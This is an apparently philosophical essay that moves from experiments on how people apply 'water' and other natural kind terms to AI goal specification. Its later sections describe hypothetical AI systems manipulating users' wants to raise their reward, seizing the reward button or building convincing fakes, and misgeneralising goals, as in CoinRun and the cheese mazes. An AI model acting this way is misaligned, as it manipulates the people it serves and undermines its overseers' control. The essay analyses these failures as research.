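The classic study of "water" is Barbara Malt's *Water Is Not H2O* (1994). If people decide what is water by its chemical composition, they should think that the liquids they call "water" contain more H2O than the liquids they don't. Malt asked participants to estimate how much H2O both kinds of liquid contain, and their estimates didn't account well for what they called water. On average they put tea at 91% H2O and salt water at 83%, although salt water is water and tea presumably is not. In the other experiments, participants rated how typical various waters are, how similar pairs of them are, and whether certain sentences sound acceptable. The four experiments had 159 undergraduate participants in total.

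The similarity ratings suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also affect whether people think of it as water. Malt took the sentence judgements to suggest that "water" may have one sense that requires H2O and a more general sense, in common use, that covers mixtures.

The philosopher Barbara Abbott offered a simpler explanation. People know that tea is mostly water, but they call it "tea" because that word is more informative. If she is right, what people call a liquid doesn't show what they think it is. The psychologist Paul Bloom suggested instead that people think of water both as a natural substance and as something with a function for us, like an artefact. Malt's estimates of H2O don't show why people avoid the word "water" for tea, so we can't use them to choose between these explanations.

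In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated Malt's tasks in Italy and compared chemists with laypeople. They collected their examples with a word game in which players guessed an unusual kind of water that an opponent had in mind. Four of the 17 players named white spirit. Its Italian name, *acquaragia*, contains the word for water, so a list of "waters" can reflect vocabulary as much as beliefs about liquids.

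In the main experiments, composition mattered more to the chemists than to the laypeople in deciding what counts as water, but it only partly explained how the chemists thought of water. This fits Lewis's view, since chemists have reasons to compare liquids by composition. It also fits Putnam's, since we would expect people who know more about the nature of water to rely on it more when they apply the word. However, laypeople have generally heard that water is H2O, so ignorance of the formula probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

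Whether people in one culture give more weight to hidden natures than people in another can depend on the example. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a study in which Machery and others gave people in ten countries two stories, one about lemons that turn into something like oranges after an explosion and one about a liquid that is exactly like water except in its chemical structure. Indonesian and Indian participants gave more weight than Americans to the hidden nature of the lemons, but less to that of the liquid. More educated participants gave hidden natures more weight, especially for the liquid.

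### The liquid that is and is not water

*Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2020) reports the most direct test of context. It used stories by another researcher, Pam Corcoran, about a liquid, a metal and a population of animals that seem just like water, gold and tigers but have a different chemical or genetic make-up. When Corcoran asked people whether these belonged to the familiar kinds, their answers averaged near the middle of the scale but clustered towards its two ends.

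Tobia and colleagues added a third option. Besides answering that the liquid is water or that it is not, participants could say that there is a sense in which it is water but ultimately also a sense in which it isn't truly water at all. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension questions. The table shows the answers about things that had the right appearance but the wrong structure.

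| Kind | Is, in one sense, and is not, in another | Simply is | Simply is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of participants chose Putnam's answer about the liquid. When the thing also lacked the kind's appearance, between 69% and 81% said it simply wasn't a member of the kind, so participants were not choosing the mixed answer just because it sounded thoughtful.

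In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, from 1 for disagreement to 7 for agreement. For things with the right appearance, the averages were 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not". Both are slightly above the midpoint of 4, and the differences from the midpoint are statistically significant.

Tobia and colleagues then varied the context. Some of the 456 new participants read about a university rule that students must have water (or gold, or tigers) for a practical science examination. Others read about a town rule restricting the use of the same thing, such as a ban on making pools of water without approval, and a third group read about no rule. All participants rated a plain statement such as "The liquid from Twin Earth is water". They agreed more when they had read the town rule than when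 they had read the university rule, and context accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Context also affected judgments about fish that a laboratory had genetically modified to grow all year round. People agreed more that the fish are salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about laboratory testing. This was true of 150 people online and of 193 graduate students, nearly all at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale, so carelessness or lack of education probably doesn't explain it. For the graduate students, context accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in their answers.

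Lewis's view predicts these shifts, but there are reasons for caution. The participants had already read that the difference in structure was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", which comes close to telling them when the difference should count. People reading the town rule may also consider whether the council would want to stop somebody from filling a pool with this liquid, which is a different question from whether the liquid is water.

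Each participant also saw only one context. Because Tobia and colleagues assigned the contexts at random, we can attribute the difference between the groups to the context, but we don't know how many people would have answered differently in another context. A one-point rise in the average on a seven-point scale could mean that everyone's rating would rise by one point, or that one person in six would go from 1 to 7 while the rest wouldn't change. The first would suggest that context slightly changes everyone's standard, and the second that most people have a fixed standard and a few are very sensitive to context.

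### Two senses, changing weights or loose talk

Four explanations could account for these shifts:

- "Water" has two related senses, one for appearance and use and one for structure, and the setting suggests which to use. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, defend a view of this kind, on which a kind term sometimes follows a description and sometimes follows the causal history of the word.
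- "Water" has one standard, to which appearance and structure both contribute, and the setting changes their weights. Tobia and colleagues compare the word "healthy". Orange juice may count as healthy when vitamins matter most, but not when sugar does.
- Structure alone decides what is water, and people loosely call other things "water" when nothing depends on the difference.
- Participants judge what the council or the university meant by "water" in its rule, and not what the word refers to.

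All four predict that answers will shift between the examination and the pool, so the experiments that varied the context cannot distinguish them. It is also hard to learn much from people accepting both halves of the mixed answer. Their acceptance fits very well with the term having two senses, but a person might also say that a man of five foot eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense just because he is a borderline case. Tobia and colleagues suggest testing whether people do say this, and concede that the moderate ratings are weaker evidence for two senses than very high agreement with both statements would have been.

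To argue that people aren't just speaking loosely, Tobia and colleagues cite earlier research on a mother who cares for her children only to be seen doing so. People say that there is a sense in which she is clearly a mother, but that ultimately she isn't one at all. They surely don't mean that she is a mother only loosely speaking. This shows that this wording can express two literal senses, but not that it does so with "water". An ordinary speaker might well use it to say that a liquid is water "in a way".

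Experiments that vary the degree of resemblance are more informative. *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019) describes three experiments in which both appearance and underlying nature affected people's judgements. The judgements also changed gradually, in proportion to how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. A theory with weights predicts this kind of gradual change, as when the figure of David scored a little lower with each addition of bronze, but a theory with two sharply defined senses doesn't. However, an average can rise smoothly even if each person has a sharp cut-off, as long as the cut-offs differ, so the evidence is strongest where one person rates several samples.

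*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested the theory of two senses directly. In this online experiment, 600 participants answered one of three types of question about samples that look the same as a familiar kind but differ in structure. The results did not confirm the theory's predictions and were consistent with the view that structure alone decides. They are also compatible with the finding that appearance matters, because if a liquid must have both the right structure and the right appearance to be water, a lookalike with the wrong structure still isn't water. To tell whether both are required or structure alone decides, researchers also need to test samples with the right structure and the wrong appearance, such as the H2O that Pelman imagined as a pink solid.

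In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) also tested how people use a term instead of asking for their intuitions about it. Their participants contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, and Devitt and Porter concluded that no single theory fits all kind terms. This result is plausible, since most people have never had to decide what they would call a perfect imitation of a familiar species. Martí points out in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that such studies collect initial responses to a story. Those responses may differ from how people would use the word after living with the imitation for a year.

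The theory of two senses therefore has the most direct evidence against it, and changing weights seem to explain the shifts at least as well. Participants may still have been interpreting the rule. Researchers could test this by asking the same people what the council meant by "water" and, separately, whether the liquid is water. If only the first answer changed with the setting, context would be affecting how people understand a speaker, while the word continued to apply to the same things.

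### From usage to the nature of things

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only how people apply a word, while the essentialist's claim is about the essence of the thing the word refers to. Haukioja notes that most causal theorists accept Salmon's point that the argument about water needs a separate premise about essence. If everyone in the world denied that the liquid on Twin Earth is water, that would show that people apply the word according to chemical structure. Lewis could still say that people everywhere share an interest in structure, and that with other interests they could have compared liquids in another way.

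An essentialist can accept the actual results just as easily. If "water" has two senses, it may stand for two kinds, each with its own essence. Or ordinary speakers may be wrong about water, as they may be about who discovered Peano's axioms, and should defer to experts. Tobia and colleagues consider this second reply and compare "water" with "ribosome", whose meaning nobody would try to establish by asking passers-by. The reply has some force, but the Italian chemists only partly agreed with Putnam about what water is.

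The experiments do weaken the appeal to intuition. Kripke regarded intuition as very strong evidence, but intuitions about Gödel and Twin Earth differ between people who know the same facts, and those about Twin Earth also change somewhat with the setting. A philosopher who uses intuitions about Twin Earth as evidence about the nature of water has to explain why one group's answers in one setting should count more than the others.

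The results matter more directly to Lewis's view, because on his account speakers' interests help determine which claims about essence are true. An experiment can then reveal part of what makes such a claim true in a given setting, namely how much people there care about structure and appearance. But this holds only for settings like those the researchers tested. They asked about liquids, metals, animals and the bearers of famous names, so their results are a poor basis for inferring how much bronze an owner would accept in a clay statue.

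## Goals that name what people want, now or later

An owner who can't say how much bronze she would accept in her statue might instead tell the agent, "Give me what I want." "What I want" is still a description. It seems to avoid the trouble over clay and shape because it covers whatever she cares about, but it picks out different things as her wants change. An agent that talks to her every day can also change those wants.

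We can understand the instruction in at least three ways. On the fixed reading, it is about what she wants now. On the varying reading, it is about whatever she wants when someone judges the result. On the hypothetical reading, it is about what she would want if she were better informed.

The first two are easy to write as formulas. Let o(a) be the outcome if the agent takes action a. Let w₀ be her wants now, and w(a) the wants she will have when someone judges the result, if the agent takes action a. V(o, w) measures how well outcome o satisfies wants w.

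- Fixed reading: choose the action a with the highest V(o(a), w₀).
- Varying reading: choose the action a with the highest V(o(a), w(a)).

The agent's action appears twice in the second formula, so the agent can raise the score by changing the outcome to fit her wants or by changing her wants to fit the outcome.

Suppose she wants David to stay as it is, and the best available repair will alter it a little. The agent could instead spend months persuading her that photographs are what really matter, then supply thousands of them while the statue crumbles. With some invented numbers:

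| Action | Score by her present wants | Score by the wants she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the statue | 6 | 6 |
| Change her wants, then satisfy them | 1 | 10 |

On the fixed reading, the agent should repair the statue, because 6 is more than 1. On the varying reading, it should change her wants, because 10 is more than 6. An agent that does this hasn't misunderstood English, and she ends up with what she wants.

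A goal that names what someone wants has two readings, which differ in much the same way as Smullyan's two readings of "the number of the planets". We can find out what she actually wants and judge each possible future by how well it supplies that, or we can judge each future by what she wants in that future. The second reading is often the sensible one. Someone who asks for "whatever I want for lunch on Fridays" presumably means what she feels like eating each Friday. The second reading causes trouble mainly when the agent can influence the wants by which people will judge it.

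### Adding "actual" to a definition of value

Philosophers who define value by what people want face a similar problem. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. This definition resembles the hypothetical reading, and it raises the awkward question of whether cruelty would have been a value if we had been disposed to value it.

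Adding the word "actual" blocks that conclusion. Something is then a value if we would value it under ideal conditions, given the dispositions we actually have. When we consider a world full of people who love cruelty, we judge it by our own dispositions, so cruelty is not a value there. The same device protected descriptions of Aristotle from Kripke's modal argument.

Lewis held that his theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have brought different values, but that it "comes too close for comfort". Adding "actual" to the definition leaves some reason for discomfort. If the people in the cruel world adopted the same definition, their word "actual" would refer to their own dispositions, and they could truly say in their language that cruelty is a value. Adding the word prevents us from saying that cruelty would have been good, but it gives us no reason to prefer our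 dispositions to theirs.

The owner of a statue may not mind this, since she is asking for what she wants and not trying to justify it. But "actual" specifies only a possible world and not a time. If the agent persuades her to love photographs, then next year she will actually want photographs. To tie the goal to her present wants, she needs to say "what I actually want now" and include the date. Without the date, an agent that reinterprets "now" each morning could change her wants on Monday and serve the new ones on Tuesday.

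The hypothetical reading also has to specify a time. If she were better informed, the owner as she is today might want the clay preserved, while the owner after months of persuasion might still want photographs. So it matters which wants we start from, even when we plan to improve on them. Having more than one person adds a further difficulty, which Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes as recurring for theories like Lewis's. People may not all be disposed to respond in the same way, so "what we would want" may pick out nothing, or a different thing for each of us.

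### Two calculators

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied the same idea to machines in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary and explained why using an imaginary AI whose goal is "Do what I want".

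This AI scores a situation 20 if its programmer weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, and 60 if the programmer strongly wants Y and has 30 units of it. Having X while wanting Y, or Y while wanting X, scores nothing. If X is hard to get, the AI scores highest by making the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then providing a great many of them.

Yudkowsky thought the obvious restrictions would fail. If the programmers limit the score, the AI still has a reason to make them want something it can be nearly certain of getting. If they forbid the AI to change them at all, it can't even talk to them, because talking changes people. If they forbid only particular kinds of change, it has a reason to look for others.

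Yudkowsky compared two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first is designed to work out what 2 + 3 is. The second is designed to work out what it will itself display, so any number it displays is the right answer. Yudkowsky held that people who ask what they should do are like the first calculator. They are asking a fixed question about how to keep others from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and a great many other things, rather than "What will I decide to do?" They may be unable to state the whole question.

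Some readers thought the repair was easy. One proposed that the AI's idea of human values should depend only on events before the AI started running. Another suggested letting the AI count increases in the amount of X while holding the desire for X constant. Both proposals amount to the fixed reading, and both prevent the manipulation in the table above.

Readers of the same forum also argued about whether this makes "right" a rigid designator. Yudkowsky did not think so, because he took someone who uses the sound "numbers" for geometry to be talking about something else, not making a mistake. Others correctly replied that rigidity concerns what one speaker's word picks out in other possible worlds, not whether different speakers must use the word alike. In that sense Yudkowsky's "right" does look rigid.

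One participant suggested that our desires may fix what "right" refers to without being what the word is about, much as the stick in Kripke's example fixes which length "metre" refers to. We mostly desire things like love and friendship, not the satisfaction of our desires. On this view, those things would still be good if a pill made us indifferent to them. Yudkowsky was sympathetic but wanted a way to express the idea without the notion of reference.

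The limit on Lewis's definition applies here too. Ord and others said that Yudkowsky's position is what philosophers commonly call relativism or anti-realism, since creatures with a different fixed question would not be mistaken by their own standard. For someone instructing an AI, it matters more whether fixing the question at the start is enough to stop the AI from manipulating people.

### Reward functions that an AI can influence

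Engineers often give an AI system its goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the system might take in each situation. They usually assume that this function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model tracks the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so an action may be good according to what the person wanted earlier but bad according to what they want later.

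In the simplest example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob originally prefers never to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but as a believer he would always want to see them. His first exposure scores −100 by his original wants, and each later one scores 100 by his new wants. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so converting him is worthwhile by this measure from the third step onwards.

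Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two sets of wants and no way back from the second to the first. If the AI can reach a higher average score after changing the person's wants than the best long-run average it can reach without changing them, then over a long enough period every best plan changes them. The owner's case works the same way if it lasts several years. Suppose repairs score 6 a year, while changing her wants scores 1 in the first year and 10 in each later year. Repairing is ahead after two years, 12 to 11, but behind after three, 18 to 21.

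Having the AI plan only a short way ahead prevents slow manipulation but not fast manipulation. A misleading headline gets a click at once, and only a system that plans further ahead can take into account that readers will lose trust in it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, "reward" means the total over all steps unless the description limits it, and "inaction" means a policy under which the AI never acts.

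| Objective | Whose wants judge the outcome | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | R_θt: the wants the person has at each step | Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | R_θH: the wants the person has at the end | Almost any influence, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | R_θ0: the wants the person has at the start | Keeping people as they are, and sometimes changing them anyway |
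| Natural shifts reward | The wants the person would probably have had at each step under inaction | No help in improving on that course, and some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | R_θt, but only for policies that leave the person's wants to develop as under inaction | Doing little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | R_θt for the present step alone | Quick manipulation, and a less capable system |
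| Privileged reward | R_θ*: one set of wants that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice, and may still move the person away from θ* |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants the person could come to have | Often nothing but inaction |

Initial reward is the fixed reading, and final reward is the varying one. Real-time reward is a varying reading that someone applies at every moment. The hypothetical reading is closest to privileged reward, and Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as privileged reward.

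ParetoUD is their own proposal. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction by every set of wants the person might have. Among those policies, it excludes any that the AI could improve by some of those sets without making it worse by others. The photographs score only 1 by the owner's present wants, so ParetoUD rules them out if leaving the statue alone scores 3. But it would also rule out anything that just one of her possible later selves would dislike. For Bob, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

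The row for initial reward shows that the case of the photographs was unusually favorable to the fixed reading. In that case, the agent had to neglect the statue to change the owner's wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent satisfies the present wants of a man named Derek by changing them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. On the fixed reading, his assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, although from then on he rates every step at −10. So even an agent that gives no weight to Derek's future wants may have reason to change them.

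The fixed reading can also trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers record his wants, then under this reading the AI should keep him one, and turn him back into one if he starts to change. Recording his wants again every year may not help, because each year he will ask for the same thing.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that count clicks come close to real-time reward. Language models that learn from people's ratings of finished answers come close to final reward, which might help explain why such models flatter people. The resemblance is loose, and the examples are tiny models in which the AI knows exactly how people's wants will change, so they show that each objective can go wrong but not how often it would in practice. The results are still discouraging, because the failures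 don't come from ignorance of what people want.

Groups raise the same difficulty. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a group whose members want similar things may be easier to satisfy, which could give an AI a reason to make people more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user, and studies how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, how people are connected and how they differ.

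### Mistakes and changes of mind

Bob's case suggests the main objection to the fixed reading, which is that it preserves people's current mistakes and treats every change of mind as a loss. The objection is less serious when people are mistaken only about how to get what they want. Suppose the owner wants varnish on David because she thinks it will protect the clay, but a laboratory finds that varnish will dissolve the clay. The agent can refuse the varnish and still serve what she wants now, which is a statue that lasts.

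*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already desire from people whose values actually change. The difficulty lies with the second group. Suppose that, after a year of conversations with conservators, the owner comes to care more about the great age of the clay than about the boy with the sling. Arranging those conversations and then preserving the clay might score 1 by the wants she started with and 10 by the ones she ended with, the same scores as the manipulation with the photographs. Most people would think the conversations were kind and the manipulation was wrong, but nothing in either formula distinguishes them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where the influence can seem desirable if we keep the numbers but change the story behind them.

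A compromise between the two readings doesn't help much. If her present wants have weight p and her final wants have weight 1 − p, repair still scores 6, and the photographs score p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10, or 10 − 9p. This is less than 6 only if p is more than four-ninths, so equal weights are just enough to protect her. But if the agent can make her so fond of photographs that their score under her final wants rises from 10 to 12, equal weights favour the manipulation again. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also notes how hard it is to say what the weights should be, and questions whether a person is just a collection of selves at different times.

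Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later orders some. The assistant's response should probably depend on why her wants changed. The economics paper *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests that a person's earlier preferences are the appropriate standard when they give in to temptation, but their later ones are when they fall ill or become a parent. This sensibly implies that the assistant should refuse if Alice is merely tempted. But an agent that can influence people can often also arrange the circumstances that change their wants, so somebody must also decide which causes of change are acceptable.

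### Fixing a procedure for revision

Yudkowsky answered this objection by proposing that we fix a starting point that includes how the person would revise it, rather than a list of present wants. Ord used Q for the question that a person's "should" refers to, and asked about Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that Q includes both Mary's present concern and her readiness to respond to those arguments. "Should" then refers to what Q would develop into, which may well be everyone's pleasure. It would be acceptable for her to change by learning a new fact, but not because someone drugged her.

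This is much better than a fixed list, because the owner could come to care about the clay through her conversations, but the agent would still not be allowed to drug her into loving photographs. It also withstands the objection that her present self might not approve of the procedure. A religious fundamentalist, for example, may want never to change. Yudkowsky thought that being open to facts is always right, and admitted that this was his own moral judgement. Any procedure needs some such judgement at the start. He argued that we can't define the outcome as whatever the outcome recommends, because that either never finishes or permits anything.

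The reply is weaker where an agent can choose which facts and arguments people hear. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky would surely distrust an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts, though he would trust others to give him drugs. Whoever chooses the order of the arguments also determines the result, even if every fact is true and the owner approves of every step. She may never warm to the figure if she first hears how old the clay is, and she may never care about the clay if she first hears who modelled for the figure.

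Yudkowsky suggested considering all the possible orders together and looking for what their results have in common. This takes the choice away from the agent, but the results may have little in common. If half of the orders lead the owner to clay and half to shape, the procedure doesn't answer the question she hoped to avoid by asking for what she wants.

Another problem, which Ord raised, is that Mary may approve of a second set of values when judging by her first, and of a third when judging by the second, although she would be appalled by the third if she judged it by the first. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. Chisholm's series from Adam to Noah has the same structure. If approval at every step is enough, a patient agent can lead someone to almost any values through small, welcome changes. Requiring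 people to approve of the last set by the standards of their first would rule out many real improvements. A procedure could use either rule, or something between them, but we can't find out which is right by looking more closely at what the person wants.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) have since proposed similar limits in *Constructive Alignment*. They think that influence on what people want is unavoidable and not always bad, so an AI should serve people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is on conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. D_t measures how far these disagree at step t, and the weighted sum Σ γᵗD_t must not exceed some tolerance, where γ is at most 1 and a smaller γ gives later conflicts less weight. Another limit is on how dissatisfied people may be when they look back on what happened and judge it by the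 preferences they have at the end.

The owner who has learned to love photographs easily passes the second test, since she looks back with delight. She may also pass the first, because no longer caring about the statue leaves her with one less source of inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and in this case all the protection would have to come from those limits. They offer their account as a sketch, and anyone applying it would still have to specify which ways of changing a person's mind count as manipulation.

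A procedure can do more if it restricts the agent as well as describing the owner. For instance, she could require it to use her present wants as its standard until she revises them after talking to people it did not choose. An agent with little control over her life would find this hard to evade, but one that handles her letters, news and appointments could influence whom she thinks of asking. Carroll and colleagues would compare her later wants with those she would have had if the agent had done nothing. That comparison has a difficulty too, because doing nothing can also do harm. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post said bluntly that if nobody intervenes, people die. The owner may have hired the agent because she would never have found out what she cared about without help.

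## Goal terms in situations the speaker did not foresee

The owner had always seen David's clay and its shape together, so she had no reason to rank them until someone offered to mend David with bronze. Her instruction may therefore not settle what the agent should do, even if her wants never change.

This problem grows quickly with the number of properties. If a familiar kind of thing has n properties that always go together, people have seen only things with all n and things with none, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 unfamiliar combinations. With two properties, four rules for applying the term fit past usage: require both, require only the first, require only the second, or accept either. With five properties, there are 30 unfamiliar combinations and 2³⁰ rules that fit past usage, which is over a billion, though most of them are silly.

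Few of the unfamiliar combinations of properties occur on their own, but a capable agent makes them more likely because it can manufacture things. An agent that has to supply as much of something as possible will look for the qualifying thing that is easiest to produce, which is often something with only the properties its rule requires.

### Gloves, pictures of gloves and the glove button

Arbital's *Task identification problem*, a page from an online encyclopedia, gives the example of teaching an AI the word "glove". The user labels some examples by pressing a button. The AI may learn to aim at gloves, but it may instead learn to aim at the user's decision to call something a glove, or at anything that presses the button.

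Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, works out the details, mostly with strawberries. One person puts objects in front of the AI's camera, and another presses the button on seeing the right kind of object. For gloves, the chain of causes runs from the glove to its image, then to the second person's judgement, and finally to the button. In ordinary training these all occur together, but an AI that can act is able to separate them:

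| Event | Glove present | Image of a glove | User judges it a glove | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone puts out a glove | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A screen in front of the camera shows a glove | no | yes | no | no |
| The AI makes a convincing fake | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A small robot runs to the button | no | no | no | yes |

Yudkowsky argues that an AI looking for whatever best predicts the labels will settle on the button being pressed. Suppose the user slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf by accident. A theory about what presses the button can explain that label, but no theory about gloves can. If 3 labels in 1,000 are slips, "it is a glove" predicts 997 correctly and "something pressed the button" predicts all 1,000. The problem may also appear late, because an AI that understands gloves but not people may seem to have learned the right goal until it understands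 people well enough to find the better predictor.

In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Yudkowsky says the teacher is trying to convey that one of the things that caused this image is a strawberry. Putnam's "this liquid is water" has the same structure. "The same kind of thing as this" helps only a learner who already knows which part of the causal chain "this" refers to. People rarely notice that they rely on this knowledge, because other people nearly always pick the same part.

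The obvious fixes have problems. The AI could stay very close to the approved examples, buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket, but then it can't do much that is new. Its designers could forbid it to explain the labels by what the user thinks, but it might then describe the object in such detail that the description amounts to a theory of what fools the user. Experiments can make things worse. If the AI presses the button to find out whether the label is about gloves or about button presses, it gets the label, which is evidence that the label is about button presses.

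Stuart Armstrong, who has researched AI safety at Oxford and at the company Aligned AI, is more hopeful in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the podcast AXRP. He agrees that the best explanation of the training data is always "wireheading", in which the AI takes control of the measurement of its own reward. But if the AI learned from videos of happy people, the idea that there are people in the world who are sometimes happy also fits the data well, and it is much easier to find than an idea about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. So if designers could rule out wireheading, the next candidate might be roughly what they wanted. Armstrong gave 40% odds that some formula defines wireheading clearly enough for this, and said that he had not proved the rest. Even with such a formula, the convincing fake might remain, because an AI can make one without touching the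 button.

### Red food and moved cheese

A hypothetical organism, Fred, lives where all food is red and nothing else is. Fred may be searching for what nourishes it or for red things, and an observer can't tell which, because both searches lead to the same objects. To find out, the observer has to change the surroundings, for example by dyeing the food blue and scattering some red stones. If Fred goes for the stones, it was tracking colour, but if it goes for the blue food, it may still be tracking smell rather than nourishment. The observer can discover that Fred relies on a proxy, but could only confirm that it doesn't by testing every possible change.

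If Fred starves among the red stones, we need some further reason to think he was after food before we can call red a proxy for it. An organism that simply wanted red things would starve in the same way.

AI researchers call the corresponding failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system remains capable in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend. Armstrong described a platform game, CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the far right during training. The agents learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when someone moved it.

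*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar case, in which a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The paper proves that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough, ordinary training can accept a mouse that always goes to the corner. As an invented example, suppose the mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and 1% of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere. The corner mouse averages 0.99, which passes if the trainers accept anything within 0.02 of the best possible score. In a new set of mazes where 95% have the cheese elsewhere, it averages 0.05.

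Their remedy uses regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one:

regret = best possible score − score of this policy

An adversary chooses the mazes that make the regret as large as possible, and training aims to minimize this worst-case regret. The adversary always moves the cheese for the corner mouse, which gives it a regret of 1, while a mouse that looks for cheese has a regret of 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret will also score within ε of the best on any set of mazes the adversary could have chosen. In their experiments in small simulated worlds, a standard training method produced the failure. Regret-based training resisted it better, though not always.

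The proof assumes that the trainers can reward the right behaviour in the unusual mazes. They can do this when the goal is cheese, because everyone knows what the mouse is supposed to find. But if the goal is David, they would already have to know whether the bronze figure counts. The method is a good way to find cases like this, but someone still has to decide them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that when any two goals call for exactly the same best behaviour throughout training, the trained agent may pursue the wrong one in other situations. More training of the same kind would not help.

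### What trained agents do with properties nobody ranked

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent usually does not behave erratically when the properties of its goal no longer appear together. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape not seen in training, and ran 100 trials with each pair.

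Nothing in the training required an agent to rank a blue cross against a red ring, but the agents did so fairly consistently. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

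Shape generally mattered more to the agents than colour. Agents that had learned two goals still valued features of the first goal, even those the second lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and valued the second goal's other feature much less, than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history. In a simplified version, an agent that has learned to pursue a red cross scores other objects by a weighted sum of the properties they share with it. The same kind of sum picked out David's counterparts in the laboratory and at the exhibition. If shape has a weight of 0.8 and colour 0.2, a blue cross is worth 0.8 of a red one, and a red ring is worth 0.2. The weights for David came from what people cared about, but nobody chose the weights in the mazes. Brown and Young attribute the priority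 of shape to a known bias in this type of image-processing network. If a user cared about colour instead, the agent would consistently extend the goal to the wrong objects.

All the agents had the same type of network and moved through the same kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. Agents of another type might favour colour. But the experiment shows that an agent's behaviour in new cases can be orderly and still be unrelated to its user's priorities.

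### Ghosts and trees

In *Goal-concept identification* (2016), Yudkowsky treats the strawberry case as a problem of communication and sets aside the question of what we should mean by "strawberry". But sometimes people's own concepts are the problem. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about latent variables, which people infer and don't observe directly. For example, we care about trees and other people's happiness, though our eyes receive only light.

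Wentworth wants other people, including those he will never meet, to actually be happy and not just seem happy to him. Suppose an AI shows him pictures of two possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so he ranks the worlds about equally. If other pictures show news reports of mass graves and he ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that he prefers genocides nobody reports. Observing his behaviour won't correct this, because he acts on what he believes is happening. The AI also can't learn from his choices how much he values the happiness of people he can't affect.

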